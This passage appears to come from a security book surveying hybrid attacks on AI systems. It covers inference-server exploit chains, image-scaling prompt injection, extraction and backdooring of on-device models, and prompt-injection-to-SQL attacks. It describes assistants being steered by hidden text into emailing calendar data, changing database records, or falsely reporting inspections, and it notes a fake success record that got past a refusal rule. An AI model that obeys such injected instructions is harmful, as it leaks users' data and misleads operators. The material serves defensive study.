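The attack on Malheur worked only with address space layout randomisation (ASLR) switched off. With ASLR, the operating system places a program's code and data at unpredictable memory addresses each time it starts, so an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know which address to write to. A wrong guess usually crashes the program. Stevens and colleagues noted that a second bug could reveal the right address. A flaw published in February 2026, CVE-2026-22778, combines two bugs in this way.

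It affects vLLM, an inference server for language models, some of which also accept images and video. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes the chain:

1. The attacker sends vLLM an invalid image. The Python library that tries to open it produces an error message containing a memory address, and vLLM returns the message to the attacker.
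2. The attacker sends a second request with a link to a video. vLLM downloads the video and passes it to OpenCV, which uses a bundled copy of the video library FFmpeg to decode it.
3. The video consists of JPEG 2000 pictures, and a malformed one causes a heap overflow in the decoder.
4. With the address from the first step, the attacker can use the overflow to run commands on the server.

The leaked address reduces the possibilities from about 4 billion to about 8, according to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. At one guess a minute, trying them all would take about eight minutes instead of more than 7,000 years.

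The overflow comes from a mismatch in size. The decoder stores a picture's brightness separately from its colour, and often keeps colour at half the width and half the height, because people notice loss of detail in colour less. A colour buffer then has only a quarter of the space of a brightness buffer. The file can specify which channel goes where, and the decoder did not check that the channel would fit. For a picture of W by H pixels at one byte each, writing the brightness into a colour buffer puts

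W × H − (W/2 × H/2) = 0.75 × W × H

bytes outside it, so the attacker can choose the size of the overflow by choosing the size of the picture.

The chain affected vLLM from version 0.8.3 until the fix in version 0.14.1, but only on servers running a model that accepts video. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) adds that vLLM requires no login by default. Setting an access key did not prevent the attack, because one route processed the video before checking the key. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. An assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), made the day after publication, lists no known exploitation but rates the attack as automatable.

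The FFmpeg flaw was public nearly five months before the vLLM advisory. MITRE's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) dates it to 9 September 2025, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* identifies it as the flaw on which the chain depends. An administrator who updated the operating system's FFmpeg in the meantime could have remained vulnerable, because OpenCV's Python package contains its own copy. Some administrators could not have fixed even the system copy. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025), Ubuntu's developers left the flaw in three older releases because the fix would have required too many changes.

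GitLab's *GHSA-qr4w-53vh-m672* (2024) records that older OpenCV packages also bundled a vulnerable copy of libwebp, a library for another image format. Updating a bundle can cause other failures. In April 2026, the developer rdwj reported in *Make opencv-python-headless an optional dependency* that a newer OpenCV package made vLLM crash at startup on systems that enforce US government encryption standards. Going back to the previous package would have restored the vulnerability that the newer one fixed. vLLM installed OpenCV by default, even for users who never processed video, so rdwj proposed installing it only for those who need it.

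The published chain ends with control of the server, but an attacker could presumably go on to copy the model's weights, plant a backdoor in them or change the answers, since the server needs access to all of these to run the model. Many vLLM servers run openly available models, so copying the weights would often be pointless, and the users' data or the answers would be more valuable.

### NVIDIA's Triton server

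An attack on NVIDIA's Triton, an inference server that runs models from many frameworks, also started with an error message. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, published by the cloud security company Wiz in August 2025, concerns the part of the server that runs Python models. This part consists of two processes that exchange data through shared memory, a region that both can read and write. Anyone who knows the region's name can ask for access to it, so the name has to stay secret.

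Wiz found that an oversized request to the Triton inference server produced an error message containing the full name of an internal shared memory region. Triton also lets customers register their own shared memory, to avoid sending large inputs over the network, but it did not check whether a name belonged to a customer or to Triton itself. An attacker could therefore register the internal region and read and write it with ordinary requests, without logging in.

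Wiz says this access can lead to code execution but withheld the details of that step. It lists model theft and manipulated answers among the possible consequences but describes no demonstration of either. An attacker might not need code execution to change a prediction, because the region carries messages between the server and the process that runs the model, but this is also an inference.

NVIDIA fixed the flaws with the release of Triton 25.07, less than three months after Wiz reported them. The update also fixed 14 other vulnerabilities, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Triton Vulnerabilities Could Let Attackers Hijack AI Inference Servers*. *CVE-2025-23329* (2025), an entry by Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes another flaw in the same shared memory region that affected versions before 25.08 and could crash the server.

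A new employee at Trail of Bits found two more flaws in Triton during a training exercise. Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025) explains how an attacker could crash the server by sending a request in a very large number of tiny pieces. For each piece, which took 6 bytes to send, Triton reserved 16 bytes on the stack, a limited area of memory for temporary data. A 3 MB request was enough to crash the server because it used about 8 MB of stack memory, the usual limit on Linux. At least one of the flaws was more than five years old.

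Both flaws received a severity score of 9.8, the same as the vLLM chain, although the employee tried and failed to execute code. Trail of Bits still considers code execution realistic, citing Wiz's work. The score alone therefore doesn't indicate whether anyone has demonstrated a takeover or only a crash.

A similar flaw in handling such requests appeared in September 2025. Snyk's *Out-of-bounds Write Affecting nvidia-pytriton package* (2025) reports that the flaw also affects PyTriton, a Python package that contains its own copy of Triton. PyTriton had no fixed version, so users had to replace that copy themselves.

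### Wrong answers from a working server

Inference servers can also produce the silent errors that Stevens and colleagues looked for in OpenCV. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested vLLM and a similar server, SGLang, in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*. Such servers process many users' requests together and save intermediate results in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid repeating calculations for text they have already processed. If the server mixes up these results, one user's request can affect another user's answer.

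This happened in their tests. In one example, the model confidently gave a value taken from somebody else's request. In another, it reasoned for much longer than normal. All the requests were valid, and the server reported no error. Such a mix-up can damage an answer and reveal part of another user's data.

Language models often vary their wording, so a changed answer does not prove a bug. The researchers' fuzzer repeats a suspicious request under controlled conditions and finds the first word or part of a word that differs. It treats the difference as harmless if the model assigned the original choice almost as high a probability as the new one, and reports a possible bug if the original was much less likely. Like steered fuzzing, this method can detect wrong answers from a program that is still running.

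Zhao and colleagues report 15 vulnerabilities, although their table lists only 13. The developers confirmed 10, including all seven that involve corrupted or mixed-up data. In another case, one user's valid request made others wait 1,361 times as long for the first word of an answer, and then stopped their requests completely. The team ran these tests on a very small language model to save time, but the faults lie in how the server handles requests, so a better model would not remove them.

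### Images that change when a program resizes them

Resizing can help an attacker even if the library has no bug. Many models accept images of only one size, and some services shrink large uploads to save computing power. Shrinking an image discards information, and an attacker who knows which resizing method the program uses can choose what remains.

The simplest way to shrink a picture, nearest neighbour, keeps one pixel from each block. Reducing a picture from 896 by 896 pixels to 224 by 224 keeps one pixel in 16. Suppose four neighbouring pixels have brightness 10, 200, 200 and 200. A person looking at the full picture sees a light area with an average brightness of 152.5, but if the program keeps the first pixel, the model receives a dark one with a brightness of 10. An attacker can therefore hide a second picture inside the first by setting the values of the pixels that will be kept.

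More elaborate resizing methods combine several pixels, which makes the attack harder but does not prevent it. Bicubic resizing calculates each new pixel from 16 old ones but weights some more heavily, so an attacker can concentrate the changes on those.

Researchers first used image scaling to attack older vision models, for evasion, poisoning and backdoors. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) applies it to prompt injection. The team hid instructions in the dark parts of a picture, where they were practically invisible at full size. Resizing the picture turned the background red and made the text stand out in black. A language model that accepts images could then read and follow the text.

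The attack worked on the AI service Genspark and on several Google products, including Gemini's web interface, Vertex AI Studio and Google Assistant on an Android phone. The team first had to find out how each system resized images, because libraries such as OpenCV and PyTorch implement the same resizing method differently. They used test pictures, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, in which each method leaves characteristic distortions.

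In the most serious demonstration, a user gave a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. Once resized, the picture contained instructions to use Zapier, a service that connects applications, and the assistant emailed data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. This was a complete hybrid attack on a production tool. Resizing delivered the prompt injection, and the theft depended on an unsafe configuration that approved every Zapier action without asking the user. Trail of Bits describes this configuration as the default for that connection.

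A preview of the resized image would have exposed the hidden text, but Gemini CLI showed no preview and Vertex AI Studio showed the original image. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them, and showing users exactly what the model receives. It considers looking for a safer resizing method unreliable. It says the strongest defence is to require user confirmation before sensitive actions, because this also stops prompt injections that arrive by other routes.

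The attacker must control individual pixels, which is possible with an uploaded file but not with a camera pointed at a real scene. A man-in-the-middle on the warehouse's video feed would have this control, but could also alter the frames directly. Thinkst's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), the abstract of a later conference talk, extends the idea to audio processing and other steps that change an input before the model receives it. Trail of Bits suggests that phones and other small devices may be more vulnerable than the systems it tested, because they more often require a fixed image size and use simple resizing methods.

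## Models inside mobile apps

A mobile app with an on-device model delivers the model to everyone who installs it, so an attacker doesn't need the server flaw required to reach a model on an inference server. Suppose the maker of the warehouse detector also sells a phone app for guards on patrol, and the app contains the same detector so that it works without a signal. An intruder can install the app, extract the model and study it without accessing the warehouse's network.

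### Taking the model out of an app

An Android app is a compressed archive that anyone can unpack into program code, native libraries and other files, often including the model. Many model files have recognisable names, such as those ending in ".tflite", the format of Google's TensorFlow Lite framework for phones. Others have arbitrary names, but the app also needs a framework to run the model, and the framework's libraries contain text that identifies it.

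Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, searched 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores in this way and found 1,468 that ran models on the phone. To identify encrypted models, the researchers measured how unpredictable each file's bytes were, on a scale from 0 to 8. Encrypted data look random and score almost 8, whereas unencrypted model files typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. In 602 of the apps (41%), the developers had left the models unprotected, so unpacking the app was enough to extract them. On Google Play alone, the share was about 74%.

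Another 109 apps contained a machine-learning library but no model, so they presumably download one after installation. If the download is unprotected, a man-in-the-middle attacker could replace the model, much as an attacker could with the language packs of Samsung's keyboard.

Encryption protects the stored file, but the app has to decrypt the model before using it, and an attacker who controls the phone can read the app's memory. Sun and colleagues used a common tool to insert code into running apps, and usually copied large blocks of memory just before the app released them. By then the app had decrypted and loaded the whole model. They recognised models by their format, or because a block was the same size as the encrypted file. One lending app encrypted each of its models, packed them together and encrypted the package, but the researchers still recovered the decrypted models.

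The researchers tried to extract models from 82 apps. They never got the model to run in 53, partly because many Chinese banking and lending apps require a local bank account or phone number. They extracted models from 18 of the remaining 29. They report a success rate of 66%, but 18 out of 29 is 62%. A criminal with a local bank account would not face the same obstacle, so the 53 untested apps may be no safer than the others.

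The 18 successes affect many more apps because developers often license models from the same few suppliers. Sun and colleagues counted 347 apps with the same models and the same protection. One encrypted model, which checks that a live person is in front of the camera, appeared in 81 apps. An attacker who extracts it from the least protected of these apps also has the model used in the other 80.

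### Who is harmed when the attacker owns the phone

Model extraction directly harms the company that built or licensed the model. Sun and colleagues found that a licence to use one supplier's face recognition offline cost between $50,000 and $200,000 a year. They estimated that developing a comparable model would cost $772,040, including $725,000 to employ five engineers for a year. They also found 60 cases in which apps from different companies shared a licence, which may indicate piracy.

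A service that trusts the app's result can also lose money. More than 100 of the apps used on-device models for banking and loans. Such an app films the applicant and compares the face with the photo on an identity card. Someone with the model's weights could use them to make an image that passes the check, then borrow money in another person's name. Sun and colleagues described this risk but did not carry out the attack.

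It may be simpler for a fraudster who controls the phone to change the app so that it always reports a successful check. This is another version of Schneier's swapped labels. An adversarial example is more useful if the lender can detect a modified app, or if its server checks the pictures again with the same model.

Other users are at risk because they normally have the same model as the attacker. An altered picture that fools the attacker's copy will also fool theirs, but the attacker still has to get the picture in front of their cameras. To use a modified app against them, the attacker has to get it onto their phones. Most research on mobile models stops before this step.

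### Adversarial examples made on public models

Phone versions of models are often built only to make predictions. The attacker can read the weights, but the framework does not calculate the gradient that the fastest attacks need. Two early studies avoided this problem by identifying the public model that the app's developers had retrained, such as Google's MobileNet.

Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, collected 62,822 apps from Google Play and extracted 267 TensorFlow Lite models. Of these, 182 were copies of standard Google models, and 43 of the other 85 were more than 80% similar in structure to a public model. They chose ten of the 43, prepared adversarial examples on the matching public models and tested those examples on the ten app models.

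The researchers report that they successfully attacked all ten apps, counting an attack as successful if at least one of 11 methods worked on at least one of ten pictures. On average, 23% of the altered pictures fooled the app's model. The rate fell to 7% when the researchers used a randomly chosen public model instead of the matching one. The attack worked best on models that developers had barely changed. It succeeded 57% of the time against a skin-cancer model that was 98% similar to its public original, but only 4% of the time against a model for spotting rotten fruit that was 30% similar.

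Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, made a closer imitation of the app's model. They compared the app's model layer by layer with the public model it was based on to find which layers the developer had retrained. They then retrained the same layers of the public model to distinguish only two categories, the one they wanted the app to miss and the one the app most easily confused with it. They could calculate gradients for the resulting model.

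Of 63,112 apps, 394 contained TensorFlow Lite models. Of these, 114 used models other than Google's standard ones, and 53 of the 114 had models retrained from public ones. The attack worked on 38 of the 53 (71.7%), or a third of the 114. It failed mostly because the file listing the model's categories was missing or there were too few suitable pictures for training.

In three apps, a wrong answer could harm the user. A skin-cancer app failed to recognise melanoma in 47 of 50 altered pictures, and in the published example it reported healthy skin. A driving app misread 38 of 50 pictures of stop signs, reporting one as a speed limit. An app that reads out the value of banknotes for blind people misread 28 of 50 pictures of a 500-rupee note, in one case as 2,000 rupees. These demonstrations cover the steps from unpacking the app to producing a wrong answer, but not how an attacker would get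 an altered picture into someone else's app. The stop sign is the most plausible case because a driver does not control what is on the sign, but the alteration would have to work on a real sign seen from a moving car.

*SoK*, a survey of research on mobile models (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), describes two tools that convert a phone model back into a form that supports gradient calculation. With such a tool, an attacker who extracts a model has full white-box access to it and no longer needs an imitation.

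### Repackaged apps and backdoors

An attacker can also alter the extracted model, put it back in the app and distribute the result. The survey describes several ways to do this. DeepPayload, like ShadowLogic, adds a branch that checks for a trigger to the model's computation graph. TYPHON changes selected weights directly, without training. MalModel hides malicious code in the model's parameters, so it attacks the phone more than the model. The survey also describes a method that leaves the model unchanged and instead alters the app's code for resizing, rotating or colouring pictures, so that the model receives distorted input.

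Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, tried to make such backdoors harder to notice. Their method, BARWM, rebuilds the phone model in a trainable form, retrains it on a mixture of normal pictures and pictures with a trigger, and converts it back to the phone format. The model's structure stays the same, so someone inspecting the graph would not find an extra branch.

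The trigger is different for each picture. A neural network hides a short text in the picture by making faint changes that depend on the picture's contents, and the retrained model responds to these changes. On four standard image classifiers, BARWM's backdoor worked on an average of 93% of pictures with a trigger, compared with 78% for DeepPayload. BARWM reduced accuracy on normal pictures by 3 to 9 percentage points. DeepPayload reduced it by at least about 35 points on the two larger classifiers, though this result depends on the researchers' own version of DeepPayload. A developer might notice a loss of 9 points, but an ordinary user has no earlier measurement to compare it with.

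Wei and colleagues collected 38,387 Android apps and extracted 89 models. They understood 11 of these well enough to use as targets, including models that recognise traffic signs, banknotes, pneumonia and retinal disease. On real app models, BARWM's success rate was on average 12.5 percentage points higher than DeepPayload's.

A trigger of this kind suits someone who can edit the picture before the model receives it. An intruder who walks past the warehouse camera can't do that, so a backdoor that responds to a yellow umbrella would work better. The intruder could perhaps hold up a printed picture with a hidden trigger, because the hiding technique was designed to survive printing and photographing.

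Wei and colleagues describe a security camera that mistakes a rifle for a mobile phone because an attacker has secretly replaced its model. They do not explain how the attacker replaces it. An attacker who alters a phone app lacks the developer's signing key, so Android will not install the altered app as an update to the genuine one. The victim has to install it separately, for example from an unofficial store. Someone who can persuade a victim to do this can usually also steal passwords or messages, which may be worth more than a wrong classification.

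Huang, Zheng and colleagues criticise much of the field on similar grounds, writing that many attacks assume strong access to the victim's device or inputs. Controlling another person's input is difficult because the user normally decides what to photograph, and inserting code into an app already on someone's phone is impractical and detectable. They consider extraction more realistic because it happens on the attacker's own phone.

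The criticism applies to attacks on other users, but is weaker when the attacker is the user. A loan fraudster holds the phone, chooses what to show the camera and can install any version of the app. An attacker who wants to reach other people's phones could also alter the model before the developer puts it in the app, for instance through a model registry. The app store would then distribute the altered model in a genuine, correctly signed app.

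One backdoor in the survey would suit this route well. Developers often compress a model for phones by rounding its weights to 8-bit numbers, and an attacker can choose the weights so that the rounding activates a backdoor. The full-precision model behaves normally when the developer tests it. This is a differential between two forms of one model, like the two readings of a safetensors file. The survey describes only the backdoor, and the link to a registry is an inference.

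### Apple's system models

Phones also contain models that belong to the operating system. On Apple devices, they sort text messages, control when the battery finishes charging and rank suggestions. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, collected 1,137 model files and bundles from six system images and two devices, including many copies of the same model from different platforms. They found that 368 of the 1,137 exposed unencrypted learned parameters.

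The test for unencrypted weights in compiled models took a sample of up to 64 KiB from each file and checked whether the bytes formed plausible numbers. The test is lenient. Of the 281 weight files that passed, 43 did so only on samples in which all the numbers were the same, and a stricter test excluding those would leave 238. The sampling could also miss some exposed weights. Either way, anyone who downloads Apple's public system images can read several hundred model files.

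A sender could fool the message filter with invisible characters, without access to the recipient's phone or knowledge of the model's weights. The researchers inserted such characters into 20 test messages that the Indian-English version had classified correctly, and it changed its answer on 13 of them. The iPhone and iPad versions were identical files and made the same mistakes. Attackers may not need this trick, however, because the filters labelled 8 or 9 out of 10 phishing messages as "transactional" without any manipulation. The researchers did not test where the messages would appear in a user's inbox.

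Agyemang and colleagues also edited weights on a test device. One small model chooses between grouping events together and showing the most recent one. Replacing four of its four-byte weights changed the answer from grouping to most recent for seven of eight test inputs and produced a tie for the eighth. The edit changed 16 bytes, about 8% of the 208-byte weight file. A 64-byte edit to another model, which predicts whether the user will engage with a widget, reversed its answer on every test input.

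The researchers found no check of the weights when the system loaded a model. The protection they observed was the sealed system volume, a read-only part of the storage whose integrity the device verifies at startup. They could write to it only because they had jailbroken the device, which removed Apple's restrictions, and a restart restored the original models. An attacker who controls the startup process could make the changes permanent.

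These experiments differ greatly from an attack on an ordinary iPhone. The researchers used a virtual machine and tested the 16-byte edit on only eight inputs. They loaded the altered models through Apple's programming interface and did not observe a system service make a different suggestion. An attacker with this much control over a phone could also read its messages directly. Apple delivers some models separately from the operating system, but the study excluded interception of model downloads, so it provides no evidence about whether a man-in-the-middle could replace one.

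### From one copy to another

When every phone runs the same model, as with Apple's message filters, an attacker who extracts one copy has white-box access to all of them. A developer could instead give each user a slightly different model. In *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps.

The VeilNN defence builds a separate version of the model for each user. It adds neurons and layers whose effects cancel out, and splits or merges existing layers. These changes disguise the model's structure but leave its answers the same. VeilNN also changes the weights slightly, which affects the answers and makes an attack that works on one copy less likely to work on another.

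The three-input detector from the first section shows why small changes may not be enough. An attacker with the original weights, (1, −2, 0.5), changed the inputs from (1, 1, 2) to (0.8, 1.2, 1.8) and silenced the alarm. The table shows how the same input change affects two invented variants, both with the original bias of 0.5.

| Copy | Weights | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's | (1, −2, 0.5) | 0.5 | −0.2 |
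| A slightly different copy | (1.1, −1.9, 0.4) | 0.5 | −0.18 |
| A very different copy | (1, −0.4, −0.3) | 0.5 | 0.28 |

The alteration moves each input against the sign of its weight. The slightly different copy has the same signs as the original, so the attack works almost as well. In the very different copy, the third weight has the opposite sign and the second is much smaller, so the score remains positive and the alarm sounds. But such a copy will also classify some ordinary pictures differently from the original, so the developer has to choose between accuracy and protection.

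Zhang and colleagues measured this trade-off on standard image classifiers. At one fairly strong setting of VeilNN, adversarial examples made on one altered copy of a model fooled other copies 45.51% of the time. The rate rose to 80.03% if the attacker had the original model. VeilNN changed performance on the normal task by 3.29% on average, although the paper also gives an upper limit of 2.5% for nearly the same settings. Adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples to make it more robust, stopped none of the attacks when the attacker had an identical copy. Training a separate model for each device worked nearly as well as VeilNN but would require far more training.

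An attacker with one copy of the model can still expect to fool almost half of the other copies. The developer also has to keep the original model secret, which is harder if it is similar to a public one. App stores would have to deliver a different model to each user. The researchers did not test real apps.

### What the defences cost

Research on defences has concentrated on theft. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers published between 2019 and 2025. About a quarter of the attack papers dealt with theft of intellectual property, compared with half of the defence papers. About a third of the attack papers dealt with adversarial attacks, but the reviewers found no defence paper that addressed them. The gap is partly due to how the papers were classified, because hiding a model also makes adversarial examples harder to prepare. Huang,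 Zheng and colleagues count obfuscation as a defence against both theft and adversarial attacks.

Encryption is the most common protection, and it stops someone who only unpacks the app. Sun and colleagues contacted 12 major vendors whose models they had obtained. Five replied, and one had not known its models could leak. Two others said they had no practical way to protect theirs.

Obfuscation disguises a model without changing its output. ModelObfuscator renames parts of the model, hides its parameters and adds unnecessary layers. Its developers later showed that an attacker could defeat it by monitoring the app as it runs. They also built DynaMO, which spreads the correct information across pairs of operations.

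MMGuard ties the model to its app. The model gives correct answers only with a key derived from the app's signature, and the app does not run a model whose hash has changed. This would stop an attacker from simply replacing the model with a backdoored one. However, the checks run on the attacker's phone, so the attacker can try to remove them.

A trusted execution environment is a part of the processor that even the phone's operating system cannot read. TZ-LLM runs a whole language model inside one. NNSplitter keeps only a few essential weights there, and the rest of the model is nearly useless without them.

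Watermarking helps a model's owner prove theft but does not prevent it. THEMIS changes some weights so that the model gives unusual answers to inputs the owner knows. If a competitor's app gives the same answers, the owner has evidence that it contains the stolen model. The evidence may disappear if the thief converts the model or filters its inputs and outputs.

The table gives the measurements that Huang, Zheng and colleagues collected. They come from different experiments, so they don't rank the defences.

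| Defence | Measured protection | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| ModelObfuscator | Structural similarity to the original falls to 0.67 | About 1% more time and 20% more memory; app grows by 3.2 to 59.8 MB |
| DynaMO | Weight extraction falls from 98.76% to 52.52% | 28.1% more memory |
| MMGuard | Stolen or altered models become unusable | 50–69% longer startup (449 ms on average); worked on 37 of 43 apps |
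| NNSplitter | Accuracy without the protected weights falls to 10% | Needs trusted hardware to store and restore 0.002% of the weights |
| TZ-LLM | Weights and intermediate results stay in trusted hardware | First word takes 5.2–28.3% longer, later ones 1.3–4.9% |
| THEMIS | Watermark works in over 80% of cases | Up to 12.76% lower accuracy; worked on 327 of 403 apps |

Trusted hardware offers the best protection against the phone's owner, because reading the app's memory no longer reveals the model, but it is also the hardest to deploy. In 2020, Sun and colleagues found that 54% of apps with on-device models used the phone's graphics processor, which trusted environments could not easily access. Newer systems such as TZ-LLM can use a phone's AI processor securely, but Huang, Zheng and colleagues write that no widely adopted software yet makes this easy for developers across different phones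 and frameworks.

Some designs save time by running only part of the calculation in trusted hardware and sending the rest, in disguised form, to a faster processor outside it. An attack called ArrowMatch recovered private weights from such a system by comparing the disguised weights with those of the public model they were derived from. Developers who start from a public model therefore make theft easier even when they use trusted hardware. A fix exists but adds 46% to the running time.

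Hiding the weights also leaves the attacker with black-box access. The phone's owner can give the app as many pictures as the phone can process, and no server counts the queries or blocks suspicious ones. Even if the app shows only the winning label, which makes query attacks much slower, the attacker can automate them. One group in the survey recorded apps' answers, trained a substitute model on them and used it to fool the original models. Trusted hardware would therefore slow the intruder who wants to fool the guards' app, but it wouldn't rule out the attack.

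## Web applications that trust a model's output

A hybrid attack can also start with the model and end in the software around it. Many web applications automatically send a language model's answer to a database, display it as a web page, fetch an address it contains or run it as code. If an attacker can influence the answer, each of these actions can expose an ordinary web vulnerability.

An application should treat a model's output like text typed by a stranger, because a stranger may have shaped it. The prompt usually combines the developer's instructions, the user's question and retrieved material such as emails or documents. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a language model doesn't inherently distinguish instructions from data. It predicts the next token from all the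 text so far, so a sentence in a retrieved email can steer the output much as the developer's instructions do. Attackers without access to a chatbot can therefore still influence it by writing something it will read, which researchers call indirect prompt injection. In *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common web security risks, compares passing on unchecked model output to giving users indirect access to additional functions.

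### Four routes from an answer to a web flaw

Applications query databases in a language called SQL. In a traditional SQL injection, an application pastes a visitor's text into a query, and the database runs part of that text as a command. Chatbots that answer questions from a database often let the model write the whole query, so an attacker can request a malicious query in plain English. The flaw is that the application doesn't limit which queries each user can run.

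The second route is cross-site scripting, as in the DeepSeek case from the first section, where the user's browser ran a script contained in the model's answer. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, explain that the attacker supplied an encoded script and asked the model to decode it. The script could read the token that kept the user logged in. The application should have escaped the model's answer before displaying it, so that the browser would show the script as text instead of running it.

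In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes a server send a request to an address the attacker cannot reach directly, such as an administration page open only to the server itself. A chatbot that fetches web addresses is vulnerable if nothing checks the destination. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a concert-ticket assistant without such a check and tested it with seven models in April 2026. They tried four direct attacks ten times each. Llama 3.3 complied every time, Qwen3 Coder and DeepSeek R1 complied nearly every time, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never complied. The ten attempts took place in one conversation, so an early refusal or success probably influenced the later ones.

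The researchers then added a list of permitted addresses to the model's instructions, which stopped all the direct attacks. But when they hid an instruction in a concert review that claimed the list had been extended, Llama 3.3 fetched the forbidden page in all ten attempts, while the other six models did not. A check in the application's own code would have worked with any model, because the application could build the address itself from an event number.

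The fourth route is code execution. Some applications pass the model's answer to a template engine, a program that fills in web pages and evaluates certain expressions as code. Others let the model write part of a system command. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe how aws-mcp-server, which lets AI assistants run commands for Amazon's cloud services, accepted an extra command added to a legitimate one. Outsiders often cannot reach such a program directly because it runs on a developer's computer, but the security company Snyk showed that hidden text in a file could reach it through the developer's coding assistant. The program should have checked the command and its arguments before running them. A sandbox would limit the damage if that check failed.

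### From a delivery note to a database command

Suppose the warehouse has a chatbot that answers staff questions about deliveries. Before it writes a database query, it reads relevant delivery notes, which suppliers upload themselves. An employee asks what will arrive on 8 December, and the model should write:

```
SELECT supplier, item FROM deliveries WHERE arrives = '2026-12-08';
```

One note, however, contains a sentence saying that goods from supplier 12 count as inspected and that the records should reflect this. The model follows the sentence and writes:

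```
UPDATE deliveries SET inspected = TRUE WHERE supplier = 12;
```

If the application runs this command through an account with full permissions, the database marks the goods as inspected although nobody has looked at them. If the account is read-only, the database rejects the command.

A fixed query template stops it earlier. The developer writes the query in advance and leaves a gap for the date:

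```
SELECT supplier, item FROM deliveries WHERE arrives = ?;
```

The model now supplies only a date. The database receives the query and the date separately, so it cannot run the date as a command. Programmers call this a parameterised query.

| What the note makes the model do | Read-only account | Fixed template |
|---|---|---|
| Change a record | Stopped | Stopped |
| Read staff phone numbers from another table | Stopped only if the account cannot read that table | Stopped |
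| Look up the wrong date | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Tell the employee that supplier 12's goods have passed inspection | Not stopped | Not stopped |

The last row describes a realistic problem. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections against models that produce industrial compliance documents, and 65.1% of 3,000 attempts succeeded. Attempts to falsify information worked best, with success rates from 74% in procurement to 97% in predictive maintenance.

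A template also does not check who is asking. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a public case in which a customer-service chatbot looked up orders by number and gave out other customers' email and delivery addresses. The order numbers had a fixed prefix and six digits, so there were at most a million to try, and the chatbot did not limit the number of requests. The query should also have returned only orders belonging to the logged-in customer, using the customer's identity from the login and not from the model.

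Templates restrict a chatbot to questions its developers anticipated, which defeats much of the purpose of using a language model. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that turn questions into queries, recommends parameterised queries, read-only access and checks on the output. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian point out that parameterised queries are not enough when the model writes the query itself. Protection then depends mainly on read-only access and output checks.

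### Success rates of prompt-to-SQL attacks

*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023) tested seven attacks on a job-listing website with a chatbot. The chatbot used GPT-3.5 and LangChain, a popular library for connecting language models to other software. Its database account could read and change everything in the database. The researchers ran each attack 30 times, on two versions of the chatbot where possible, one limited to a single database query per question and one that could make several.

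All but one of the attacks succeeded every time, and the exception succeeded 60% of the time. Without restrictions, the chatbot deleted a database table on request. The researchers then instructed the model to refuse any command that changed data. A simple request to ignore this rule failed, but a longer prompt that included a fake record of the command succeeding worked. When they told the model to show users only their own data, an attacker could get around the rule by claiming to be someone else.

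The most complex attack began with a job advertisement containing hidden instructions. When another user asked for descriptions of available jobs, the chatbot changed a third person's email address to the attacker's, then answered the question without mentioning the malicious advertisement. The exception at 60% was a simpler attack of this kind, which made the multi-query chatbot say there were no jobs.

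These percentages measure how repeatable the attacks were, not how often a new attack would work. The researchers had set the model to vary its answers as little as possible, so 30 runs of one prompt mostly gave the same result. They also tried the attacks on six other models and had to rewrite most of the prompts. GPT-4 was the most resistant, and the email attack did not work on it.

Pedro and colleagues then tested four defences on a chatbot they had added to an online bookshop application:

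| Defence | Attacks stopped, of seven | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only database account | The four that changed data | Negligible |
| Rewriting each query to cover only the current user's rows | The two that read other people's data | 1.87 ms |
| Loading the user's own data into the prompt in advance | The same two | 0.7 ms |
| A second language model that checks query results | The two that used planted text | About 0.4 seconds |

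Together the defences stopped all seven attacks, but the researchers had designed them with these attacks in mind. Only the second language model stopped the false answer about jobs, and that model is itself vulnerable to prompt injection.

Newer models resist simple attacks better. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian could not reproduce techniques like those of Pedro and colleagues on the models they tested in 2026, although they did not try to improve the prompts. Database assistants still have other weaknesses. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six assistants, including commercial products from Databricks and Google, and found that each had at least five of eight types of weakness. Their attacks included planting SQL in table cells and column comments. In at least three of the assistants, they could exploit a shared database account that had more access than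 the person asking.

Read-only access does not prevent all leaks. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an attacker asks for the total tax paid in all regions, then for the total in all regions except North. If North has only one taxpayer, the difference is that person's tax. Each query is harmless alone, so a check that tests each one separately will allow both.

For prompt injection in general, *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that content filtering reduced the success rate from 73.2% to 41.0%, and a full set of layered defences reduced it to 8.7%. An attacker can try more than once, however. If every attempt had an independent 8.7% chance, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be

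1 − 0.913¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

Real attempts are not independent, and most of the attacks that still succeeded were sophisticated, so a skilled attacker could do better than this and a careless one could do worse.

### EchoLeak and its successor

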